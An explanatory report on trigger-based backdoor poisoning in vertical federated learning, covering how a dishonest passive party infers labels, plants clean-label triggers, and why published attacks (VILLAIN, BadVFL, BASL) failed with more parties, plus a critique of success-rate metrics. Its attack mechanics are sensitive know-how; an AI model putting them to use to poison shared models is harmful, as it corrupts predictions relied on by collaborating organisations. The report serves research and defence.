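# Why trigger-based backdoors often fail on test data: training and test distribution shift in poisoned federated models

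## What is a backdoor in a federated model?

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training. The model still answers ordinary inputs correctly, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the model gives an answer the attacker chose in advance, called the target label. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes a street-sign detector that works well under normal conditions but mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign carries a certain sticker, such as a smiley face.

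In federated learning, several parties train a model together without showing one another their data. Google introduced it in 2016 for data spread over many devices. *Federated Machine Learning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) widened the term to cover collaboration between organisations, which privacy law and competition often prevent from pooling their records. *Villain* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that this privacy also helps attackers, because the server that coordinates the training may not inspect a participant's data or local model, so a dishonest participant can tamper with its part of the training unobserved.

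### Two ways of dividing the data

If all the data were in one table, with a row for each person and a column for each feature, such as age or account balance, horizontal federated learning would divide the table by rows. Yang and colleagues give the example of two regional banks that have few customers in common but record the same features because their businesses are alike. A central server sends both banks the same starting model. Each bank trains its copy on its own customers' data and sends back the updated parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. The server combines the two sets, usually by averaging, and sends out the result for another round. When training ends, both banks have the whole model.

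Vertical federated learning divides the table by columns. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that wants to predict how risky an applicant would be to insure. A maker of wearable devices has activity data on the same people, and a healthcare centre has their medical records. The insurer is the active party, which holds the labels (here, each existing customer's risk class) and makes the final prediction. The other two are passive parties, which supply features and have no labels. An active party may also have its own features, but it has only labels in the version studied in *Is the Trigger Essential?* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026), the source of the explanation for failed triggers discussed in this report.

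### One sample's path through a vertical system

Before training, the parties match their records, so that customer number *i* is the same person for all of them. The insurer then announces which customers belong to the next batch, and each passive party looks up its own features for them. Write $x_i^k$ for the features of customer *i* that passive party *k* holds. The party feeds them into its bottom model, a neural network $f_k$ with parameters $\theta_k$ that it trains and keeps on its own premises. Out comes an embedding, a vector of numbers:

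$$e_i^k = f_k(x_i^k;\ \theta_k)$$

The data holder shares only the embedding. A person could not read a heart rate or a diagnosis from it, but it contains whatever information the bottom model has learned to extract from the features.

The insurer collects the embeddings from all *K* passive parties and combines them. The commonest way is concatenation, which means laying the vectors end to end, so that two embeddings of 64 numbers make one of 128. (Some systems add or average them instead.) The combined vector goes into the top model *g*, the insurer's own network with parameters $\varphi$, which produces the prediction:

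$$\hat{y}_i = g\big([e_i^1,\ e_i^2,\ \ldots,\ e_i^K];\ \varphi\big)$$

During training, the insurer knows the right answer $y_i$ and computes a loss $\ell(\hat{y}_i, y_i)$, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. To lower the average loss over all samples, the insurer computes gradients, which measure how the loss would change if a given number rose slightly. It uses the gradients for $\varphi$ to adjust the top model, and it sends each passive party the gradient of the loss with respect to that party's own embedding, $\partial \ell / \partial e_i^k$. Each party then uses the chain rule to compute the gradients for its bottom model's parameters $\theta_k$ and adjusts them. The parties repeat this for each batch and go through the whole training set many times.

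A passive party therefore knows its own features and bottom model, the embeddings it sends and the gradients it receives. It does not see the labels, the top model or what the other parties send. An attacker in a vertical system has much less information than one in a horizontal system, where every participant has all the features of its own samples, their labels and a copy of the full model.

### Changing labels and leaving them alone

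In its simplest form, a backdoor amounts to training on two tasks at once. Xuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning*, write the combined loss for a model *F* as

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \ell\big(F(x),\ y\big) + \ell\big(F(x+T),\ y_t\big)$$

where *T* is the trigger and $y_t$ the target label. The first term rewards correct answers on clean samples. The second rewards the target label whenever the trigger is present, whatever else the sample contains.

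An attacker who controls the labels can add the second term directly. For example, if the task is to classify photographs and the target label is "airplane", the attacker takes pictures of dogs, ships and frogs, adds a small white square to each, and relabels them all "airplane". Nothing in a picture of a dog suggests an airplane, so the model can fit these samples only by relying on the square or by memorising them individually. Bai and colleagues call this a dirty-label attack.

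In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to training samples without changing their labels. The white square therefore has to go only on pictures already labeled "airplane". On pictures of dogs, it would teach the model to associate the square with "dog", and on every training picture, it would appear equally with all labels and so predict none of them. But the model can recognize an airplane from the wings and the sky without using the square. Xuan and colleagues give this as a cause of failed backdoors, since the top model may link the ordinary features to the target label and ignore the trigger. Clean-label poisoning is therefore the weaker method, and an attacker with a free choice would seldom prefer it except for concealment.

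In horizontal learning, a dishonest participant can relabel its own samples because it holds their labels, but in a vertical system only the active party can read or alter the labels. A dishonest passive party is therefore limited to clean-label poisoning, which works only on samples that already have the target label. It does not know which samples those are, so it must first guess, a step known as label inference.

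The guess is possible because traces of the labels reach the passive party. One trace is in the returned gradients. If the top model is a single linear layer with weight matrix *W*, and training uses the standard cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the combined embedding is

$$W^{\top}(p_i - y_i)$$

where $p_i$ lists the probabilities that the model gives to each label, and $y_i$ is a list with a 1 at the true label and 0 everywhere else. Early in training $p_i$ is much the same for every sample, so most of the difference between two gradients comes from the labels, and samples that share a label tend to receive gradients pointing the same way. The embeddings hold another trace. As training proceeds, each bottom model learns to separate the classes, and the embeddings of samples with the same label gather in clusters.

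Neither trace shows which label each group has, so the attacker also needs some labelled examples. Bai and colleagues assume one known sample of the target label, while Liu and colleagues allow one sample from every class in their experiments. Zhao and colleagues argue that even this assumes too much, because the insurer doesn't have to tell the wearable company what it is predicting or how many classes there are, and none of the existing attacks could start without that knowledge. Their objection bears on how likely these attacks are in practice, but it doesn't explain why triggers failed in experiments where researchers gave the attacker labelled examples. A separate possible explanation is that the attacker guesses some labels wrong, which weakens the poisoning.

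### Who takes part in a prediction

After horizontal training, a bank can use its copy of the model alone, without the other bank knowing. A backdoor in that copy activates only if the trigger comes from outside as part of the input, like the sticker on the stop sign.

In the vertical case, no party owns a complete model. When a new person applies for insurance, the insurer has a top model that takes embeddings as input but cannot produce those embeddings itself, so it must ask the wearable company and the healthcare centre to run their bottom models again. *Robust and IP-Protecting Vertical Federated Learning against Unexpected Quitting of Parties* (2023) treats this dependence as a reliability problem, because the passive parties have to respond for every new sample and a transmission may fail. The dependence also allows a dishonest passive party that planted a trigger during training to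 add the trigger at prediction time, for any applicant it chooses.

Liu and colleagues go further, arguing that an attacker who can alter what it sends at the moment of prediction may not need a planted trigger at all. They propose an attack that leaves training untouched. They tested three trigger-based methods as competitors to their own, which is a reason for caution when interpreting those methods' poor results.

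The three differ in where they put the trigger. VILLAIN, by Bai and colleagues, adds a pattern of positive and negative values to selected elements of the attacker's embedding. BadVFL, by Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro (2023), puts its trigger into the attacker's raw features, in the small region of each image where a change most affects the classification loss. *Backdoor Attack Against Split Neural Network-Based Vertical Federated Learning* (2023), whose method Liu and colleagues call BASL, replaces the attacker's whole embedding with a trigger vector.

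Two attacks from the same year are called BadVFL, one by Naseri and colleagues and the other by Xuan and colleagues. From here on, BadVFL means the attack by Naseri and colleagues, which is the one Liu and colleagues tested. Zhao and colleagues ran both attacks and mark the one by Xuan and colleagues with an asterisk.

### From training samples to test samples

Researchers split their data into a training set, which the model learns from, and a test set, which they hold back until after training. The test set stands in for the new cases the model would handle in use, so it shows whether the model has learned something general. A model can do well on the training set and badly on the test set, for instance because it has memorised particular training samples.

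Nearly all experiments on vertical backdoors use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten equal classes. Naseri and colleagues used the standard split of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. The photographs do not come from separate organisations, so researchers imitate a vertical system by cutting each one into pieces and giving each party one piece. With two parties, the attacker may have the left half of every picture and the honest party the right half. Zhao and colleagues consider such divisions artificial and include CIFAR-10 in their benchmark only as a point of reference.

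If the target label is again "airplane" and the attacker poisons one percent of the training set, the default rate in the experiments of Bai and colleagues, then 500 photographs are poisoned. All of them show airplanes if every label guess was right. At test time, the attacker wants the trigger to make the model label other images "airplane". The attacker may want this for only one class, such as dogs, in which case "dog" is the source label, or for every non-target sample, meaning every image whose true label is not "airplane". Of the 10,000 test images, 9,000 are non-target samples.

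So the trigger has to work despite two differences between the training and test data. The test photographs are new, and the bottom models may compute slightly different embeddings for them than for the training photographs. Most of them also belong to classes other than "airplane". In plain clean-label poisoning, the trigger appears in training only alongside airplane features, so the trigger and the rest of the picture support the same answer. On a test image of a dog, the honest party's half of the picture still supports "dog", and the top model has had no training sample in which the two conflict. A model can therefore label every poisoned training sample "airplane", which makes the backdoor appear to work, and still label a dog image with the trigger "dog".

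The papers that introduced VILLAIN, BadVFL and BASL all report that their triggers had high success on test data. But when Liu and colleagues tried the same methods in systems with three or four passive parties, most of the triggers had almost no effect on the test set, although the training figures suggested that the attacker had planted them.

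## How is a backdoor's success measured on training and test data?

The usual measures of a backdoor's success on training and test data count different kinds of samples, so they would differ somewhat even if the trigger had no effect on the model.

### The attack success rate

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR). Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of critical survey), write it as a conditional probability. With $F$ for the model, $T$ for the trigger and $y_t$ for the target label, it is

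$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\big[F(x+T) = y_t \;\big|\; y \neq y_t\big]$$

The attack success rate (ASR) is the probability that the model answers with the target label when the trigger is added to a random test sample whose true label $y$ is not the target label. Researchers estimate it by counting how many non-target test images get the target label once they carry the trigger. If the target label is "airplane", CIFAR-10 has 9,000 non-target test images, and a model that labels 8,100 of them "airplane" has an ASR of 90 percent.

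*Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) excludes target samples in the same way. If the attacker cares about only one source label, researchers can narrow the denominator further. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, study an attack that changes only training labels and measure its success on the 1,000 test images of the source class.

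Other researchers use the same name for different calculations. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a separate survey that covers 183 papers on backdoor defences, divide the number of backdoor activations by the number of triggered inputs, with no rule that excludes target samples. They also list the lack of standard terms and metrics as an open problem for the field. Zhao and colleagues include the target class on purpose. They compute the rate separately for each of the $C$ true classes and then average the classes with equal weight:

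$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{\text{triggered samples of class } c \text{ that the model labels } y_t}{\text{samples of class } c}$$

Equal weights prevent a very large class from dominating the result, which matters for realistic datasets with classes of unequal size. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a stricter definition that counts only samples the model originally classifies correctly as a class other than the target.

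### The measures of Liu and colleagues

Liu and colleagues needed more than one success rate because their attacker has to guess labels, and some guesses are wrong. They call their measure for the training phase the backdoor implantation rate (BIR). They define three versions of it in words, which can be written as fractions using the following notation. Let $A$ be the training samples whose true label is the target label, $M$ the training samples that the attacker manipulated by adding the trigger, and $\hat{y}_i$ the label that the model gives to sample $i$. Then $A \cap M$ contains the samples for which the attacker guessed right.

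$$\text{tBIR} = \frac{|\{i \in A : \hat{y}_i = y_t\}|}{|A|} \qquad \text{mBIR} = \frac{|\{i \in M : \hat{y}_i = y_t\}|}{|M|} \qquad \text{rBIR} = \frac{|\{i \in A \cap M : \hat{y}_i = y_t\}|}{|A \cap M|}$$

The prefixes stand for target, manipulated and real. Suppose CIFAR-10's training set contains 5,000 airplanes, and the attacker adds the trigger to 500 photographs, 400 of airplanes and 100 of birds. After training, the model labels 4,750 of the 5,000 airplanes "airplane", including 396 of the 400 with the trigger. It also labels 30 of the 100 triggered birds "airplane". Then tBIR is 4,750/5,000, or 95 percent, and rBIR is 396/400, or 99 percent.

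The value of mBIR depends on what "correctly" means in Liu and colleagues' definition, the share of manipulated samples "correctly predicted as target labels". If it only means that the model gave the label the attacker wanted, the birds labelled "airplane" count and mBIR is 426/500, or 85.2 percent. If it has its ordinary meaning, that the label matches the image, the birds don't count and mBIR is 396/500, or 79.2 percent. On the second reading, every wrong guess by the attacker lowers mBIR, whatever effect the trigger has.

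The denominator of tBIR contains both the airplanes with the trigger and the far more numerous airplanes without it. The definition is also ambiguous about whether the triggers stay in place for the count.

For test data, let $M'$ be the test samples that the attacker manipulates and $S$ the test samples whose true label is the source label. The two success rates are

$$\text{mASR} = \frac{|\{j \in M' : \hat{y}_j = y_t\}|}{|M'|} \qquad \text{rASR} = \frac{|\{j \in M' \cap S : \hat{y}_j = y_t\}|}{|M' \cap S|}$$

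Liu and colleagues do not make clear which samples belong to $M'$. They intend mASR for an attacker who manipulates samples with any label, and rASR for an attacker who manipulates only samples that seem to have the source label. Yet they report both rates for every method, and their definitions do not specify whether both rates come from the same manipulated samples, or whether those samples may include some that already have the target label. They also call the two kinds of attack "dirty-label" and "clean-label", although they differ in the choice of test samples, not in the training labels.

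The label inference success rate (LISR) measures how often the attacker guesses labels correctly, but Liu and colleagues give no formula for it. It could be the share of all samples that the attacker labels correctly, or the share of samples guessed to be airplanes that really are airplanes. An attacker who recognises airplanes well but confuses the other nine classes would score high on the second measure but low on the first, even though clean-label poisoning depends mainly on recognising the airplanes.

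Main task accuracy (MTA) is the share of trigger-free test samples that the model labels correctly. It is needed alongside ASR because a model that labels every image "airplane" has an ASR of 100 percent without any backdoor if "airplane" is the attacker's target label. On a balanced ten-class test set, that model's MTA is only 10 percent. Abad and colleagues found that only about 48 percent of the defence papers at AI conferences and 39 percent of those at security conferences reported accuracy on clean data, while 65 and 80 percent, respectively, reported ASR.

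Zhao and colleagues also report an "MTA", but theirs is a macro-F1 score. A class's F1 score combines the share of its true members that the model finds with the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct, and macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores over all classes. Their MTA figures are therefore not directly comparable with those of Liu and colleagues, especially when the classes differ in size. Zhao and colleagues also use macro-F1 to measure label inference.

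### What a useless trigger scores

A hypothetical test set has 1,000 samples, with 100 in each of ten classes. A model correctly classifies 90 percent of the samples in each class, and its errors are spread evenly across the nine other labels. Adding the trigger changes none of its predictions.

The model labels 90 of the 100 airplanes as "airplane". It mislabels 90 of the 900 other samples, and 10 of these errors (one in nine) are "airplane" labels.

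| Samples in the denominator | Number | Labelled "airplane" | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target samples | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Non-target samples | 900 | 10 | 1.1% |
| All samples | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

A trigger that has no effect can have a measured success rate of 90, 1.1 or 10 percent, depending only on which test images are counted. The 90 percent is the model's ordinary accuracy on airplanes, and the 1.1 percent comes from its ordinary mistakes.

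Even a working trigger can also raise the rate of target-label predictions only slightly on target samples, because the model already labels most of them correctly. A perfect trigger would raise the rate from 1.1 to 100 percent on non-target samples, but only from 90 to 100 percent on target samples. The possible increase may be even smaller on training data, because models often fit their training samples more closely than new ones. If a model already labels 99 percent of its training airplanes correctly, a trigger can add at most one percentage point.

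For this reason, a high tBIR or rBIR does not prove that the attacker planted a trigger. A model trained without the trigger would also give most target samples the target label. Liu and colleagues cite an rBIR above 99 percent on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as confirmation of successful implantation, but a model that simply recognises the digit could produce the same figure.

Comparing rBIR with tBIR does not fully solve the problem. In the invented CIFAR-10 figures above, the rate was 99 percent for triggered airplanes and 95 percent for all airplanes. The trigger might explain the difference, but so might the way the attacker chose the samples. An attacker who looks for samples resembling a known airplane will tend to pick typical airplanes, which a model would probably classify better than average even without a trigger.

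The three rates in the example follow a general rule. If a model has accuracy $a$ in each of $C$ equally large classes and its errors are spread evenly over the other classes, a trigger with no effect has a success rate of $a$ on target samples, $(1-a)/(C-1)$ on non-target samples and $1/C$ on all samples. The last rate does not depend on accuracy, so a more accurate model would not bring it closer to zero.

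This affects how to read the results of Zhao and colleagues, whose ASR includes the target class. If they try every class as the target in turn, a trigger with no effect scores $1/C$ on average even when the errors are uneven, because each sample has one predicted label and so counts as a success for exactly one target. Several of their figures are almost exactly at that level. VILLAIN has an ASR of 9.99 percent on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. BAEVFL, an attack designed for vertical systems that encrypt their exchanges, has 5.56 percent on KUHAR, which has 18 classes, and 33.33 percent on Vehicle, which has three. A trigger with no effect would also score one third on Vehicle, so that figure doesn't show that the backdoor partly works.

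The uncertainty about $M'$ affects mASR in the same way. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Liu and colleagues with four passive parties, the three trigger-based methods had mASRs between 7 and 10 percent. A useless trigger would score about 10 percent if the manipulated samples came from all ten classes, and less if they excluded airplanes.

Real errors are also spread unevenly across pairs of classes. Dey and Islam trained a model on CIFAR-10 with no corrupted labels and applied the trigger to test images. The model labelled 6.1 percent of the triggered dogs "cat", but only 0.1 percent of the triggered trucks "deer". A success rate of 6 percent would therefore be no evidence that an attack turning dogs into cats had worked, but for trucks and deer it would be sixty times the rate without poisoning. Dey and Islam conclude that success rates for different pairs of classes are not comparable unless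 researchers also report the rates without poisoning.

### Comparing eight rates

The remedy is to measure the no-trigger rate, which is how often the same samples receive the target label when no trigger is present. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* includes a version of it, the share of clean inputs on which a model shows the attacker's target behaviour. With the no-trigger rate in hand, the trigger's effect is a difference:

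$$\text{effect} = \text{rate with the trigger} - \text{rate without the trigger}$$

Both rates must come from the same samples and the same trained model. In the 1,000-sample example, the effect is 90 − 90 = 0 percentage points on target samples and 1.1 − 1.1 = 0 on non-target samples, as expected for a trigger that doesn't change the model's predictions.

To explain why a trigger failed on test data, researchers need this difference for target and non-target samples in both the training and test sets, which requires measuring eight rates.

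| Samples | Rate without the trigger | Rate with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Training, target | Ordinary fit to the target class | Close to 100% with or without a backdoor; rBIR belongs here |
| Training, non-target | Ordinary errors on familiar samples | Whether the trigger can override features the model has already seen |
| Test, target | Ordinary accuracy on the target class | Little room for an increase |
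| Test, non-target | Ordinary errors on new samples | The standard ASR |

Liu and colleagues report figures for only some of these cells and give no matching rates for samples without the trigger. Their rBIR is measured on triggered training samples of the target class, and their rASR on triggered test samples of the source class. The two rates therefore differ in both dataset and true label, and either difference could produce a large drop from rBIR to rASR.

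The cell for triggered non-target training samples would separate them. Researchers can fill it by adding the trigger to copies of the training images of dogs and running the finished model on those copies. This requires no retraining and is simple in an experiment where the researchers control every party.

The trigger generalisation gap is the difference between the trigger's effect on training data and its effect on test data. Suppose the effect is 80 percentage points on training photographs of dogs and 5 on test photographs of dogs. The model has learned to let the trigger override a dog's features, but the trigger mostly fails on new photographs, so a difference between training and test data is a plausible cause. If the effect is 5 points on both, the trigger was already too weak on the training photographs, and a difference between the datasets explains little or nothing.

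Reporting both rates also makes the target row more useful. If the model labels 99 percent of the poisoned airplanes "airplane" both before and after the researchers remove the trigger, these samples provide no evidence that it relies on the trigger. If the rate falls to 60 percent after removal, the model depends on something that the removal took away. It may have learned a general rule about the trigger, or it may have memorized those particular samples in their altered form, so even a large drop does not show that the trigger works on other images.

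The stricter ASR also removes ordinary errors, by counting only samples that the model classifies correctly without the trigger. In the 1,000-sample example, it leaves 810 of the 900 non-target samples, and a useless trigger scores 0 out of 810. But the eligible samples then differ between models, whereas subtraction uses the same samples for every model. The stricter ASR also excludes samples that the model already misclassifies, which may be the easiest to push towards another label.

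Neither method shows that the poisoning caused the effect. A trigger can change predictions even in an unpoisoned model, for example by covering the part of an image that distinguishes a truck from a car. The risk is greater in a vertical system, as the triggerless attack of Liu and colleagues shows.

To attribute a backdoor's success to poisoning, researchers need to apply the same trigger to a model trained without poisoning. Dey and Islam do this to obtain their floors for dogs and trucks. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026), which studies models that analyse computer programs, also sets out a reference ASR from an unpoisoned model. For classification tasks, it tests only samples whose true label is not the target, so that the ASR measures the trigger's effect rather than how common the target label is.

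If a paper omits the no-trigger rate, it can sometimes be estimated from the model's accuracy. If the classes are equally large, the no-trigger rate on non-target samples, averaged over all targets, is $(1-a)/(C-1)$, where $a$ is the overall accuracy and $C$ is the number of classes. On CIFAR-10, the models of Liu and colleagues were about 65 percent accurate in the experiment with four passive parties, which gives 0.35/9, or 3.9 percent. An attack success rate of 3 percent in that experiment would be no better than ordinary error for an average target, although the no-trigger rate for any particular target could be higher or lower.

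This estimate can be badly wrong when the classes are unequal. If 770 of 1,000 test samples have the target label, a model that gives every sample that label has an accuracy of 77 percent. Its rate on target samples and its ASR are both 100 percent, although the trigger has no effect. On Criteo, a two-class dataset about clicks on online advertisements, Liu and colleagues report an accuracy of about 77.5 percent and success rates close to 100 percent for every attack. Those figures might reflect working triggers or models that give nearly every sample the target label, and only the no-trigger rate could distinguish the two.

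### Averages over target classes and repeated runs

A single success rate often hides large differences between target classes. If a trigger works perfectly for one target class out of ten and does nothing for the other nine, where the rate stays at 1.1 percent, the average ASR is about 11 percent. A backdoor that is weak in every class could produce the same average but would need a different explanation. Reporting only the class in which the trigger works would overstate the backdoor's success.

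Zhao and colleagues repeated each attack on Satellite, a four-class image dataset, with different target classes. Almost every attack had its highest ASR when the target was the largest class. The imbalance grew when attackers targeted all classes at once, with BASL (called BackSplitVFL in the paper) reaching 100 percent for the largest class and failing completely for the others. A model may also choose the largest class more often when unsure, so that target could have a high no-trigger rate. Researchers should therefore calculate the trigger's effect for each target before averaging.

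Repeated training runs can differ just as much. Each run starts from a random seed, a number that determines things like the initial parameters and the order of the training samples. If a trigger has a success rate of 100 percent in two runs and 0 percent in three, the average is 40 percent, even though no run had that result. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with four passive parties, BadVFL had an mASR of 9.19 percent with a spread of ±11.23. A spread larger than the mean usually indicates that a few runs differed sharply from the rest.

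The ASR can also depend on when training stops. Zhao and colleagues observed the ASR of BAEVFL on Vehicle fall from 100 percent to 0 between two consecutive passes through the training data, then return to 100 percent two passes later. This makes the figure of 33.33 percent for the same attack and dataset harder to interpret, because an average over three targets would be the same whether the triggers did nothing or one worked perfectly when measured and the other two failed. Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and variance over both seeds and training passes instead of a single result from the end of training.

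Lian and colleagues saw the same kind of split in horizontal learning, where some versions of an attack either succeeded or failed almost completely, depending on the seed. They compared versions in pairs with the same participants, data and order of participation. For each pair, they reported the average difference, its range over seeds and how many seeds gave a difference of the same sign.

The same approach works for the eight rates. In each run, researchers can subtract the no-trigger rate from the rate with the trigger, then report how the difference varies across runs. Averaging each rate across runs before subtracting gives the same mean difference, but does not show whether a 40-point mean came from similar effects in every run or from large effects in only two of five runs.

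## What happened when known triggers were tried with more parties?

In February 2026, Liu and colleagues published tests of VILLAIN, BadVFL and BASL on five datasets, with three or four passive parties. They also tested them in what they call a two-party setting. Most of the triggers worked in the two-party setting but failed in the larger systems.

### How the experiments worked

Four of the datasets contain small images in ten classes: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10. Fashion-MNIST has items of clothing, and CINIC-10 is a larger collection of photographs in the same classes as CIFAR-10. On the fifth dataset, Criteo, the model predicts whether a user clicked on an advertisement.

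Liu and colleagues divided the features by random sampling along columns. For the images, these are probably columns of pixels, because the numbers of passive parties in a related experiment are exactly the divisors of the image widths. That experiment used 1, 2, 4, 7, 14 and 28 passive parties on MNIST, whose images are 28 pixels wide, and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 on CINIC-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide. Splitting MNIST by pixel column among four passive parties would give an attacker 7 of the 28 columns of each digit, possibly scattered across the image.

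The main experiments had four passive parties for the image datasets and three for Criteo. One passive party was the attacker, and the active party had labels but no features. The bottom models were small, with a single layer for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a four-layer convolutional network for the photographs. On MNIST, each embedding had 196 numbers, so if the active party concatenated the four embeddings, the attacker supplied 196 of the top model's 784 inputs.

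The attacker knew one labelled sample per class, which is enough for VILLAIN but less than BASL and BadVFL were designed to use. Zhao and colleagues list BASL among the attacks that need several known target samples, and Naseri and colleagues assume that a BadVFL attacker can collect extra labelled data resembling the training data. BASL and BadVFL may therefore have performed poorly in these tests partly because the attacker had too few labelled examples.

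### Results with four passive parties

The table gives the average results for MNIST and CIFAR-10, in percent. The three BIR columns describe training samples and the two ASR columns describe test samples.

| Dataset | Method | tBIR | mBIR | rBIR | mASR | rASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VILLAIN | 98.02 | 75.21 | 99.50 | 1.89 | 0.00 |
| MNIST | BadVFL | 98.23 | 75.47 | 99.46 | 2.05 | 0.00 |
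| MNIST | BASL | 98.16 | 67.51 | 99.51 | 1.97 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | VILLAIN | 78.64 | 20.49 | 72.06 | 7.85 | 2.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | BadVFL | 73.89 | 39.31 | 85.23 | 9.19 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | BASL | 78.01 | 13.69 | 94.28 | 9.14 | 0.00 |

With VILLAIN on MNIST, the model gave the target label to 99.50 percent of the training digits that had the trigger and belonged to the target class. On test data, it gave that label to only 1.89 percent of the manipulated digits and to none of those from the source class, an rASR of zero. A trigger with no effect would produce about the same rASR, since the MNIST models were about 96.4 percent accurate and would give a digit without a trigger any particular wrong label only about 0.4 percent of the time on average.

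The training figures are weaker for the photographs. VILLAIN's rBIR on CIFAR-10 is lower than its tBIR, so the model recognised target photographs less often when they carried the trigger. On CINIC-10, BASL had an rBIR of 57.61 percent, with a spread of ±41.05, against a tBIR of 78.52 percent. Given that spread, the model must have mislabelled most of the correctly poisoned photographs in at least one run. If high rBIR is accepted as a sign of implantation, the MNIST results fit the description of a trigger that is learned in training and then fails on test data, but the photograph results fit it poorly.

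VILLAIN's mASR on CINIC-10 was zero in every run, which is lower than ordinary error would predict. The model was only 56 percent accurate, so it would give each wrong label to about 4.9 percent of non-target photographs on average. The model may seldom confuse the target class with others. Or the trigger may have pushed predictions away from the target label, which could happen if the attacker had put it mostly on training photographs of other classes.

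Liu and colleagues' own attack, which works at prediction time without a trigger, had mASRs between 85 and 100 percent in the same systems, so one party out of four could still change the prediction.

### Four explanations, none tested separately

Liu and colleagues give four reasons for the failures. The attacker guesses many labels wrong, so it puts the trigger on the wrong training samples. The training and test data have different distributions, and the attacker plants the trigger only in the training data. The attacker also has to keep the trigger small to avoid detection during training, so the difference between training and test embeddings may be larger than the change the trigger makes. Finally, the honest parties dilute the attacker's embedding.

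These are interpretations of the results, and no experiment tests any of them separately. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the triggers work when the attacker has the true labels. They also did not measure the distance between test and training embeddings, compare it with the size of the trigger, or try triggers of different sizes. They varied the number of passive parties from 1 to 32, but only for their own triggerless attack.

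Their figures still allow some checks. They support the explanation based on wrong guesses by pointing to MNIST, where mBIR is about 75 percent although rBIR is above 99 percent. That comparison can be made more exact. Let $p$ be the share of the manipulated training samples that really belong to the target class. Those samples alone contribute $p \times \text{rBIR}$ to mBIR, so

$$p \le \frac{\text{mBIR}}{\text{rBIR}}$$

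For VILLAIN on MNIST, the limit is 75.21/99.50, or about 76 percent. On CIFAR-10 it is 46 percent for BadVFL, 28 percent for VILLAIN and 15 percent for BASL, compared with 10 percent for random guessing. These limits are approximate because the published rates are averages over several runs. At least five of every six photographs that BASL poisoned on CIFAR-10 therefore belonged to classes other than the target and kept their true labels, so the training data linked the trigger mainly to those classes. Wrong guesses could explain that failure without any difference between training and test data. They are a weaker explanation for MNIST, where up to three quarters of the poisoned digits may have belonged to the target class and the trigger still had no effect.

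The argument about detection has less support. Liu and colleagues tested the three older methods against defences only in the two-party setting, partly because success in the larger systems was already low. Any limit on trigger size in the larger systems must therefore have come from the design of the methods. VILLAIN and BASL do limit trigger size, but not strictly. BASL keeps its trigger within the largest size found among clean embeddings, and Zhao and colleagues found that the resulting embeddings were still unusual enough for a simple threshold to detect.

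### The two-party comparison

Each cell in the next table gives a method's mASR in percent, first for the larger system and then for the two-party one.

| Dataset | VILLAIN | BadVFL | BASL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.9 / 98.7 | 2.1 / 94.9 | 2.0 / 70.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 11.6 / 100.0 | 7.0 / 100.0 | 7.1 / 62.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.9 / 99.4 | 9.2 / 100.0 | 9.1 / 15.8 |
| CINIC-10 | 0.0 / 99.4 | 1.2 / 98.1 | 4.9 / 9.5 |
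| Criteo | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.9 / 100.0 | 99.9 / 100.0 |

With two parties, VILLAIN and BadVFL succeeded on at least 94 percent of the manipulated test images in all four image datasets. In that setting, as in the one with more parties, the attacker plants the trigger in training images and uses it on new test images from the same dataset. The difference between training and test data therefore cannot be enough to defeat a trigger by itself, although it might still matter in combination with something that changes when more parties join.

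How much more the comparison can prove depends on which parties held the features. "Two-party" almost certainly means one passive party and the active party here, rather than two passive parties, one of them honest. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) define a two-party system as one with a single passive party in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, and add that its training is then much like ordinary centralised training. That paper has the same first author and divides features the same way. The triggerless attack's scores also support this reading. It scores 100 percent on MNIST and CINIC-10 both in the two-party results and with one passive party, but 97 and 94 percent with two passive parties.

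Since the active party has no features, the only passive party, which is the attacker, must have all of them. The top model then receives only what the attacker sends, with no evidence for the true label from an honest party, so the attacker could control the prediction without planting a backdoor. High success in this setting is close to trivial, and it is not a good baseline for a collaboration between organisations. *Backdoor Attack Against Split Neural Network-Based Vertical Federated Learning*, which introduced BASL, describes a different two-party case, in which the party with the labels has some features, but too few, and looks for a partner to supply more.

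Moving from one passive party to four therefore changes several things together. The attacker's share of both the features and the top model's input falls from all to about a quarter. Liu, Xu and colleagues also found that the mutual information between embeddings and labels, or how much one reveals about the other, falls as the number of passive parties rises. Telling classes apart then depends less on the bottom models and more on the top model. An attacker who guesses labels from clusters of embeddings would find this harder, and its embeddings might also differ more between training and test data. The comparison is consistent with dilution, but it cannot separate dilution from these other changes.

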